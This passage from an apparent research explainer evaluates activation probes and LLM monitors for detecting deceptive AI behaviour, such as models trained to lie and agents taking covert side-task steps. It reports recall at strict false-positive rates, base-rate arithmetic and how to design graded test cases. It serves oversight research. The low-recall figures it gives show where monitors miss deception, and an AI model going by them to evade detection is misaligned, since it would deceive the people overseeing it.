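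The difference is small in AUROC but larger at strict thresholds. At a 1% false-positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than Kimi K3, a language model used as a monitor. The strongest probes are nonlinear and combine many layers and tokens, but averages of simple linear probes did nearly as well on most of the larger models.

The probes also improved on earlier results for models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven kinds of model from Cooney and colleagues' study and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. These results make the strong hope look less remote, but Hollinsworth and colleagues still expect false positives to be a challenge in real use.

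To justify an alarm, a developer needs to know its recall at a false-positive rate that reviewers can handle, not just its AUROC. Zhang and colleagues' test included 37 Gemini transcripts with false claims.

| False-positive rate per turn | Transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 |

These false-positive rates are for single turns, while the recall is for whole transcripts, which have about 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts, and a 5% rate would flag 56%.

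Lies may also be rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps and 100 of them are deceptive. An alarm with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 deceptive steps and flags 999 honest ones, so reviewers see about 11 false alarms for each real one. The alarm may be worthwhile if each review is quick and a missed lie would do serious harm.

The developer should fix the threshold before the test, using separate honest data that include fiction, sarcasm and role-play if the model will produce them. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the test data to set the thresholds for their comparison with the monitors. That makes the comparison fair, but doesn't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would work. The developer should also repeat the test when the model or its tasks change.

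### Graded test cases

To test whether a probe tracks the degree of deception, we need cases that differ in degree. Suppose a prompt says that a company earned $100 million, and we insert replies that give its earnings as $101 million, $110 million, $150 million and $200 million. We keep the wording, instructions and audience the same. If a probe trained only on examples labeled honest or deceptive gives higher scores to larger falsehoods, that order can't come from its labels, just as in the earlier test of values on one side of a cut.

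But a larger falsehood may also be easier to recognise, so the scores might rise only because the probe classifies it with more confidence. To check this, we can ask the model whether each reply matches the prompt and keep only cases where it recognises falsehoods of every size equally well. If the scores still rise, they are more likely to reflect the size of the falsehood.

To test whether a probe tracks harm, we need a different set of cases. We could keep the false statement "this rope can hold 100 kg" and change whether someone plans to use the rope to hold a plant or a person. Intent is harder to vary by degree, because a larger reward for lying may make a lie more likely without making it more intended.

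Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on politically sensitive questions. A language model rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, from 0 to 100, and they kept only answers rated below 10 or above 90. Testing the probes on the answers in between could show whether a probe's score rises with the probability of a falsehood, but not whether it rises with the size of one.

If a probe passed these tests of order, we could then test the spacing of its scores. For falsehoods about earnings, we could check whether the score rises as much when the error grows from $10 million to $20 million as when it grows from $50 million to $60 million. Deception as a whole has no unit like the dollar, so researchers would need to vary both falsehood and harm and apply the conjoint tests described earlier.
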